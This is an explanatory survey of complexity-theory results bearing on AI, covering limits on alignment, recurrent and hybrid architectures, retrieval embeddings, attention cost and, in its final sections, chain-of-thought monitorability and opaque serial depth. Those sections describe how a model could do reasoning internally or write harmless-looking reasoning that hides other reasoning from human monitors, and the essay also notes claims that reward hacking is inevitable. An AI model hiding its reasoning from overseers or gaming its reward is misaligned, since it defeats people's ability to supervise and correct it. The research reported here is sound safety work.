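Alfonseca and colleagues defend their proof by arguing that a superintelligence could run any program on data as complex as the state of the world, so a containment method would have to cover every program. This is a fair point about AI agents that write and run their own code, since a developer who has checked an agent's weights hasn't checked the programs it will write later. The developer could restrict the agent to code that a checker approves, but the checker would reject some safe and useful programs.

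In *Machines That Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), Gabriel de Melo and colleagues accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they show that developers could construct an unlimited number of provably aligned systems from a few components proven to be aligned, and they recommend requiring every system to halt. This answers the argument from undecidability, but nobody has proved such components aligned for a general-purpose language model, which is the harder practical problem.

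### Reaching agreement about values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, derives limits on alignment from the amount of communication it requires. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a value from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected values for every objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi's most general theorem is that some cases require at least on the order of M · N² · log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Nayebi infers that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

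With 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 66,000 bits, leaving out the constant. That is around 8 kilobytes, or a few pages of text. The total becomes prohibitive only with an enormous number of objectives or agents, for example if every state of the world has a separate objective.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) also proves only that agreement is this hard to reach for some objectives and beliefs. The proof uses an example in which each agent holds a random number for each objective, and the objective depends on the sum of the agents' numbers. The numbers for different objectives are unrelated, so agreeing on one objective doesn't help with the next. Human values have much more structure, since someone who objects to theft will probably object to fraud as well.

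The factor of N² looks too high even for this example, because the proof counts the bits for each pair of agents separately. If all the agents sent their numbers to one agent, which then sent back the total, the number of bits sent would grow roughly in proportion to N.

Other bounds in the 2026 paper grow with D, the number of possible states. The proof of one, for agents that learn by sampling, uses two agents whose beliefs differ by only about e^(−D), so they need about e^D samples to detect the difference. With 1,000 states, that is about 10^434 samples. But because objectives lie between 0 and 1, this difference changes an expected value by at most about 10^(−434), far below any practical tolerance. The bound matters only if the agents must agree about a rare state itself, such as a catastrophe.

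Nayebi takes these results to mean that reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in its reward, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, which would be sensible advice even without the theorem.

Nayebi's theorem isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of aligning an actual model, because it combines the best possible agents with the worst possible objectives and beliefs. Nayebi defends using ideal agents as a best case, arguing that if alignment is hard even for them, it can only be harder for real people and machines. But although real agents are worse than ideal ones, real objectives may be far easier than the worst case. The argument about Dr. Ingenia has the same weakness.

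Nayebi also calculates that two agents with limited computing power could need around 10^(10^13) steps to agree on a single objective, even if they start with the same beliefs. This figure is an upper bound for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement must take many steps. For agents with unlimited computing power and shared beliefs, Aaronson proved in 2005 that the number of messages needn't depend on the number of states.

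The bound most relevant to large models grows like M · N² · D · ν, where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. It applies to agents that first reconcile their beliefs by a particular method and learn at most a limited amount from each bit. If 300 yes-or-no features describe a situation, D is about 10^90, and even a tiny initial difference would be impossible to reconcile in the worst case. Yet language models already agree with people about most everyday questions. One likely reason, Nayebi suggests, is that models trained largely on human text may start with beliefs close to ours. The structure of ordinary questions probably helps too, because people and models can agree about them without comparing beliefs about each of the 10^90 states.

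## Architecture changes guided by complexity theory, 2023 to 2026

A lower bound for one architecture can be more useful to an engineer than a proof that covers every possible AI, because the engineer may learn from its proof which part of the design causes the limit. Since 2023, researchers have built a large language model around such an argument, and a similar argument has led to a test that leading search models fail.

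### Recurrent layers that can change sign

A recurrent layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it after each token, whereas attention looks back at earlier tokens. In a linear recurrent layer, the update is H_t = A(x_t) · H_(t−1) + B(x_t), where H_t is the state after token t, and the matrix A and the added term B depend on the token x_t. Any two successive updates combine into one of the same form, so the layer can process a long text in parallel during training. What the layer can track depends on A.

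Parity needs only one number as the state. The state starts at 1, and the layer multiplies it by −1 for each 1 in the input and by 1 for each 0. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the state becomes −1, −1, 1, −1. It is negative after an odd number of 1s, however long the input is.

Popular linear layers such as Mamba and DeltaNet couldn't track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, because their designs kept the multiplier on the layer's state between 0 and 1. A long run of 1s then pushes the state in one direction until rounding makes it constant, after which it is the same for odd and even runs. The layer could count the 1s instead, but the count would eventually need more bits than the computer stores.

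For a matrix, these multipliers are its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain directions. Yash Sarrof and colleagues proved in 2024 that layers whose matrices are diagonal with no negative entries can't compute parity at every length. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues extended the proof to other matrices, including DeltaNet's. They then changed one factor in each design so that eigenvalues could range from −1 to 1, without adding computation.

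"Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues" (Grazzi et al., 2024) proves that a finite-precision linear RNN cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long bit strings if its state-transition matrices have only positive eigenvalues. It then tests whether allowing negative eigenvalues helps Mamba and DeltaNet learn parity. Models were trained on strings of up to 40 bits and tested on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised the best DeltaNet run from 0.017 to 1 and the best Mamba run from 0 to 1. A transformer scored 0.022.

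In DeltaNet, the change also makes swaps possible. Its matrix is I − βkkᵀ, where k is a vector of length 1 and β was originally at most 1. With k = (1, −1)/√2, the matrix replaces each of two numbers with their average when β = 1 and swaps them when β = 2. One such layer can therefore track five cups as pairs of them are swapped, without generating intermediate steps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do that for sequences of every length.

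A one-layer DeltaNet learned this task. When a single move could rearrange all five objects, every model failed before 30 moves. Rearranging five objects can take four swaps. When Grazzi and colleagues spread each move over four tokens, a five-layer DeltaNet followed about 50 moves.

### Olmo Hybrid

A recurrent layer can't store an arbitrarily long list because its state has a fixed size, but attention can look up any earlier token. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a model with both kinds of layer can solve a problem that neither kind can solve alone, if TC0 and NC1 differ. Their example is a program that stores a list of bits, repeatedly swaps variables that hold positions in the list, and then looks up the bit at one variable's position. In small experiments with 128 swaps and 128 bits, a hybrid's accuracy was essentially perfect, but it fell to 57% without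 negative eigenvalues.

Olmo Hybrid is a model with 7 billion weights that closely matches the transformer Olmo 3 7B. Three-quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose state can also fade, and allows negative eigenvalues. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same loss on web text with 35% fewer.

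On RULER, a test of how well models handle long inputs, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the two models used different methods to adapt to long inputs. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the architecture alone accounts for about 6 points of the 14-point gap. Olmo Hybrid's newer method may suit hybrids especially well, since recurrent layers already encode word order.

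The results for code are awkward for the theory, because executing code is its main example.

| Stage | Code, Olmo 3 | Code, Olmo Hybrid | Math, Olmo 3 | Math, Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| After mid-training | 32.1 | 32.9 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| After long-context training | 30.9 | 32.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 |

Even the small lead after mid-training may not come from the architecture, because that stage used slightly different data and a larger batch size. On LBPP, a held-out coding test, the hybrid scored lower at every stage. Most coding tests involve writing short programs, which may seldom require following a long series of variable swaps. That would explain the code scores, but would also make it harder to attribute the gains on other tests to state tracking.

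After further training for chat and reasoning, the hybrid kept its lead over Olmo 3 in knowledge but not in difficult mathematics. Its final version solved 10.2% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 20.4% for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues suspect that rounding errors in the software contributed, as did training the hybrid on data their team had chosen for Olmo 3.

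### Why the hybrid learned faster

Merrill and colleagues trained the architectures under matched conditions, at sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights. They fitted the loss to E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the only clear difference was in B, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because the exponent is so small, this 12% difference means the hybrid needs over 40% fewer tokens to reduce the last term to the same value.

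One explanation for the benefits of more expressive architectures treats language modeling as a huge collection of separate tasks, most of them rare. A model learns each task after seeing enough examples. If the architecture can't express a task, the model has to approximate it with something like a table of common cases, which takes more examples. A more expressive architecture therefore learns more tasks from the same data, and its average loss is lower even on tests that don't involve state tracking.

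If the hybrid can express every task, while the transformer can't express 8% of them and needs 100 times as many examples for those, then the transformer's B is 0.92 + 0.08 × 100^0.22, or about 1.14, times the hybrid's. This is close to the measured ratio of 1.13. But nobody has measured the 8% or the factor of 100, and many other combinations would fit equally well.

One of Merrill and colleagues' experiments counts against this explanation. Hybrids without negative eigenvalues, which had done badly at state tracking, learned language about as well as hybrids with them. At the largest size, their losses on standard tests were 0.667 and 0.669 bits per byte, compared with 0.682 for the transformer. Hybrids that used Mamba-2, whose expressivity is limited to TC0, did worse than the transformer at 0.698. This result fits the theory, but Mamba-2 differs from Gated DeltaNet in other ways too.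 Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that more stable training may also have helped, or that Gated DeltaNet might have an unproved advantage in expressivity even without negative eigenvalues.

Older recurrent networks with nonlinear updates also give reason for doubt, because they can track state better than transformers but are worse language models. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to their small states. The paper's nonlinear layer has a much larger state, and hybrids that use it predicted text better than Gated DeltaNet hybrids at a size of 7 billion weights. Expressivity is probably only part of why hybrids learn well, and the amount of information a layer can store seems to matter at least as much.

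Other developers' hybrids Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 all use relatives of Gated DeltaNet, but without the negative eigenvalues that the theory recommends. Saving memory would be reason enough to use these recurrent layers. For an input of 32,000 tokens, one of Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers stores about 1 megabyte, while a full attention layer of similar size stores 512 megabytes.

### Embedding dimension and the LIMIT data set

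Many search systems convert each document and query into an embedding, a vector of d numbers, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how large d must be for such a system to return every set of documents that a user might want.

The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper used the sign rank of a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. An entry is +1 if the document is relevant to the query and −1 if it isn't. The sign rank is the smallest d for which d-dimensional query and document vectors can give dot products that match the signs of all the entries. Weller and colleagues proved that a search model needs at least the sign rank minus one dimensions to rank relevant documents above irrelevant ones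 for every query.

The bound is correct but weak. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) note in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that if each query has at most k relevant documents, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. Five dimensions are therefore enough to retrieve any pair of documents. One way is to number the documents and represent document t by (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). The query (−8.5, 24, −22, 8, −1) then retrieves documents 1 and 3, because its dot product with document t is ½ − (t − 1)²(t − 3)². Documents 1 to 4 score 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −8.5, and all later ones score even lower. But with 50,000 documents, t⁴ reaches about 6 × 10^18, so the computer needs around 20 digits of precision to get the signs right.

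Weller and colleagues therefore replaced the theorem with one that requires a clear gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. If a model with vectors of length 1 must be able to return every possible set of k documents out of n, with a gap of 2γ, then its vectors need at least ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ) dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With a gap of 0.2 and a billion documents, the minimum is 81 dimensions for sets of 10 and 6,177 for sets of 1,000. The second is more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest models in common use.

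But Bangachev and colleagues' results imply that the largest possible gap is about 1/√k, or 0.03 for sets of 1,000, in any number of dimensions, so the figure of 6,177 is for a gap that no model could achieve. They also proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k) is enough to come close to this limit, which helps explain why embeddings of about 1,000 numbers work for billions of documents.

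The theory led Weller and colleagues to create LIMIT, a data set of 50,000 short texts, each describing what an imaginary person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two people do. The answers cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 people. A smaller version contains only the texts about those 46. The table shows the share of correct texts each model found.

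| Model | Dimensions | Full version, top 100 results | Small version, top 2 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | many vectors per document | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | keyword matching | 93.6% | 97.8% |

The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 texts. BM25 does well because the queries repeat words from the texts. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered BM25's score on the small version by 89%.

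The embedding models can't have failed mainly because they had too few dimensions. Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly and found that 12 dimensions are enough to retrieve every pair among 46 documents, and the models have thousands. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues kept the document vectors of two existing models fixed and computed the best query vector they could find for each query. On nearly all of 20 data sets, including LIMIT, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. The models' own query vectors usually retrieved less than half.

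The difficulty was learning to produce good query vectors. After further training on some of LIMIT's queries, Qwen3 Embedding answered those queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries about the same 46 people. GTE-ModernColBERT, which compares a query with a document word by word, reached 99.8%.

Wikum and colleagues also constructed a search task that a small network can express but that would take exponentially many statistical queries to learn. Its search queries contain hidden parities of keywords, so gradient descent struggles with it as it does with ordinary parity. This difficulty can't explain the failures on LIMIT, where a single phrase identifies the answer and gradient descent successfully trained the word-by-word model.

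The dimension bound therefore led researchers to a real weakness but explained it incorrectly. A newer theorem may explain it better. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of search tasks that require exponentially large embeddings when each document has one vector, but only polynomially large ones when it has several. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, further training substantially improved multi-vector models but barely helped single-vector ones.

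### The quadratic cost of attention

For an input of n tokens, standard attention makes about n² comparisons. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that a much faster approximation exists if the numbers in the vectors are small enough. They also proved that if the numbers are slightly larger, no "truly subquadratic" algorithm, meaning one that takes at most n^(2−q) steps for some fixed q > 0, can keep its error below n^(−C) on every input.

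The second result assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which holds that SAT with long enough clauses takes almost 2^v steps for v variables. It also leaves C unspecified. As Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*, it therefore doesn't exclude a linear-time algorithm with an error of n^(−100), which would be exact for all practical purposes.

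Under the same hypothesis, Haverbeck and colleagues proved in September 2026 that no truly subquadratic attention algorithm can guarantee an error below ½ on every input when the values being averaged lie between 0 and 1. Answering ½ every time, without reading the input, already guarantees an error of at most ½. The proof turns two lists of vectors into an attention problem in which similar vectors attend strongly to each other. A truly subquadratic algorithm with a smaller error would then find a close pair faster than the hypothesis allows.

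A month later, the SAT algorithm that refuted the ordinary exponential time hypothesis refuted the strong version too, so bounds that relied on it, including those on attention, have lost their support. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derives its bounds through the problem of finding two perpendicular vectors, one from each of two lists. The refutation doesn't by itself make that problem easy, so theorists could assume directly that it is hard.

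None of this changes how much computation attention takes at practical lengths, where constant factors matter. In a typical model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attending to earlier tokens doesn't take as much arithmetic as everything else combined until there are about 27,000 of them.

Engineers were looking for more efficient attention well before 2023, because the standard method clearly required n² comparisons for a text of n tokens. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, still makes all of these comparisons but moves less data in and out of memory. Other methods compare each token only with nearby tokens or with those that seem relevant, and hybrids replace most attention layers with recurrent ones. The approximate methods work well on many ordinary inputs but aren't guaranteed to work on all of them, so developers have to test them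 on the kinds of text the model will receive.

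## Whether hard reasoning must be written down, 2025 to 2026

The limit on how much sequential work a transformer can do per token may help people who supervise AI, though engineers usually treat it as an obstacle. If a model can't carry out long reasoning internally, it has to write the reasoning in its chain of thought, where people can read it.

### The argument from serial steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, sets out this argument. When a transformer processes a token, each layer can use the previous layer's results for that token and all earlier ones. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text. It can return from a late layer to an early one only through a token that the model writes, which enters the first layer as new input.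 In a model with 60 layers, a result from layer 60 can feed into further computation only if the model writes something down.

A model might also write out its reasoning from habit, on tasks it could do without writing. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity, because further training could remove a habit, while the limit on serial steps comes from the architecture. They believe that current models have an "externalized reasoning property". This means that on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes. Complexity theory supports only the claim about working memory. The claim that people can understand the writing is empirical, based on the fact that models learn from human text and so tend to use words as people do.

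Korbak and colleagues also describe several limits to the argument. A model could write harmless-looking reasoning and do other relevant reasoning internally. Some serious harms may not require much reasoning. As models become able to do more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will be difficult enough for the property to apply.

### Opaque serial depth

"Sufficiently difficult" can't be put as a number using the theorems about transformers and circuit classes, because they describe only how depth grows with input length. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) proposed a measure that gives a number for a particular model. They avoided simply counting layers because it isn't clear what counts as one. An attention layer, for instance, does more sequential work than a layer that only multiplies by weights.

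They count steps in a circuit of simple gates instead. Each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding, multiplying or taking the larger one, or applies a function made of smooth pieces, such as a ReLU, to a single number. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function using a number of gates at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without that limit, a giant table of answers would count as a shallow circuit for almost any function.

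People can read some points in a model's computation, such as the input and output tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of computation between one of these points and the next. If a model writes 1,000 tokens, its whole computation can be up to 1,000 times as deep as a single pass, but its opaque serial depth is still that of one pass.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLUs each, and one output.

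| Layer | Multiplying by weights | Adding | ReLU | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. The total is 9.

This is only an upper bound, and here it is loose. The network has a single input, so a graph of its output against that input is made of straight pieces. The definition allows one gate to compute any such function, so the true depth is 1. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the depth of the network roughly as engineers built it. They did this by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and also wrote software that does it automatically.

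| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length | Software's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 · log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 · log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 · log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Doubling the length of the text adds between 8 and 20 steps. The software's bounds are about 28% higher because the software misses shortcuts, such as adding a constant as part of a sum that the circuit already computes.

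### How the bound grows in other architectures

Other designs let information travel much further without passing through readable text. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the width, T is the number of tokens, and K is the number of "thoughts" in a latent-reasoning model, which feeds its final internal numbers back into its first layer instead of writing a token. The last column uses 60 layers, a width of 4,096, 131,072 tokens and base-2 logarithms, with every hidden constant set to 1.

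| Architecture | Growth of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L · (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) · log D | 1.6 million |
| Latent reasoning in a transformer | L · K · (log T + log D) | 17.4 million for 10,000 thoughts |

In a recurrent network, an opaque path can run from token to token through the network's state, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the text. With latent reasoning, the path can pass through all the layers again for each thought. If a model also carried unreadable numbers in memory from one conversation to the next, no formula in L, D and T could bound its opaque serial depth.

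The recurrent figure is far too high for linear layers such as DeltaNet, a version of which Olmo Hybrid uses. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that a computer can calculate the same outputs in parallel with a moderate increase in depth. Kimi-K3, which uses related layers, is therefore somewhat deeper than an ordinary transformer of its size, but not thousands of times deeper.

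### DiffusionGemma

The answer can also depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) applied the measure to a Google DeepMind model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps, rather than writing one token at a time. After each step, the model passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. The vector is an average of the candidate tokens' embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each candidate.

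If people can't read these vectors, an opaque path can run through all 48 steps, and the bound is 608,016. If they can, the longest path covers only one step, and the bound is 23,571. The corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has a bound of 21,235, so DiffusionGemma's is either 28.6 or 1.1 times as high. (In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which would make the higher figure about a third as large.)

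Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors carry information that people couldn't read as words. They removed every candidate token with a probability below 3%, and the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In 800 conversations, most of the remaining candidates matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. These results are good evidence for the lower figure, at least for this model. But Engels and colleagues warn that a future model trained differently, for example with much more reinforcement learning, might use its vectors in ways that are harder to read. Such a model could have the same architecture, and therefore the same two possible bounds.

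The same calculations also cast doubt on a suggestion by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have lower depth than models that use all of them. The group's software gave a bound of 4,096 for one mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of weights per token. In the Gemma 4 family, however, the mixture-of-experts model has the higher bound, at 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the larger ordinary model, which has 31 billion weights.

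### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether people can read some part of a computation. One is to test whether they can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at that part. The other is to ask whether training optimized it to imitate human writing. Both leave room for argument. Sheffield and colleagues, who did their work at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Under their rule, an output counts as readable only if it meets these conditions:

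- Pretraining has taught the model to produce material that people understand, such as text, code or images, at that point.
- Developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or blends of several tokens.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats its tokens as a code for something else, such as its own internal activity.

Training also must not send gradients back through the output, because that would adjust the output to suit the next part of the network, whether or not people could still understand it.

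DiffusionGemma's vectors fail this test regardless of what Engels and colleagues found in them, so the model counts as deep. But the rule is strict only about architecture and training methods. If ordinary reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the text would still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible, but developers couldn't know in advance whether it would. Sheffield and colleagues also worried that developers would train the text to look clean, which might make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

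They also changed the circuit. Each gate can now compute any function of two 32-bit values, so fewer steps are needed. The circuit can have at most 10^26 gates. The bound for Gemma 3 1B is now 22 layers of 73 steps, 4 layers of 79 steps and 32 steps to choose the output token, a total of 1,954. The hand calculation with the earlier gates gave 4,490 for the same network. A single number therefore means little by itself, and Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

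For an ordinary transformer, their bound is roughly L · (4 · log₂ D + log₂ T + 17). With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and about a million tokens, the bound is 9,300 steps. Doubling the width adds only 400 steps, while doubling the number of layers adds 9,300. In open models, the number of layers has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers keep splitting it between model size and data in the usual way, the number of layers will grow by about 22% a year. Switching to latent reasoning with 1,000 thoughts would multiply the bound by 1,000 at once.

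The measure can also count steps that hardly matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales tables of 16 numbers in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps. The rescaling uses no learned weights, and Sheffield and colleagues call the model's high score a flaw in their definition.

### What models solve without writing

In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues, who quote this statement, think Astra may still be two or three times as deep as the best OpenAI models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some or all of its layers more than once before it writes each token, and running all of them twice would double the depth.

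Over the same period, models became able to solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models answer without showing any working, and rated each problem by how long it would take a strong competition mathematics student. The results accompany AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

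That is nearly a sevenfold increase, probably more than the increase in depth. The two increases aren't directly comparable, because both times are estimates and nobody knows how many circuit steps correspond to a minute of a student's work. Even so, anyone who predicted slow growth in unwritten reasoning because depth was growing slowly would have been wrong.

Pretraining seems to be part of the explanation. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some architectural changes also help. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposes that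 AI companies compare their progress by perplexity.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post that collects evidence on the subject, also reports a strong correlation between lower perplexity and ability without written reasoning. The correlation alone can't identify the cause, because developers lower perplexity in several ways at once, including more data, more weights and better architectures.

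### Why ability can grow below a fixed bound

The bound covers every possible setting of a network's weights, so it concerns expressivity. How much of the available depth a trained model uses well depends on learnability. With 60 rounds of addition, a network that adds numbers one at a time can add 61 numbers. A wide enough network of the same depth can add more than 10^18 if training finds the kind of shortcut that works for tracking cups.

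Training can also make a model skip steps it used to write. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained language models to do several steps of a chain of thought in a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues note that this doesn't increase depth under their definition, because the architecture and the kinds of output stay the same.

Knowledge can replace steps too. A student who has forgotten a formula may need ten minutes to derive it, but a model that has memorized it can look it up in its weights. A student also tends to try one approach after another, while a wide network might try several at once. Better pretraining could plausibly improve all of these abilities, which would fit OpenAI's finding. A score in student minutes can't separate them, because it combines the number of dependent steps with the knowledge a problem requires. A better test of the serial argument would use problems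 that need little knowledge and let the experimenter increase the number of dependent steps.

To prove that a model must write something down to do a task, someone would need both an upper bound on the model's depth and a proof that the task requires more depth than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result that some planning problems have no low-depth circuits, but it depends on an unproved conjecture and doesn't give a number for any particular plan.

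Unconditional lower bounds on depth are tiny by comparison. In the 1990s Johan Håstad proved that circuits of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates need a depth of roughly 3 · log₂ n to compute a certain function of n bits, and theorists have found it very hard to do much better for specific functions. For a million bits, that is a depth of about 60. Even Gemma 3 1B has an upper bound of 1,954, and each of its gates can compute far more than an AND or OR gate. No theorem of this kind could show that planning a cyberattack, for example, requires more depth than a single pass through a frontier model provides.

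Researchers therefore have to find the threshold by experiment. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model that has to answer immediately may not use its full ability, so a simple test can underestimate it. Training the model to answer without written steps may give it new abilities, so a more thorough test can overestimate what it could do before. Nobody can run either test until the model exists, which is why Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report depth as well as measured ability. The serial limit still applies to computations with enough dependent steps, but for at least one frontier model, some mathematics problems that would take a strong student 40 minutes fall below that limit.
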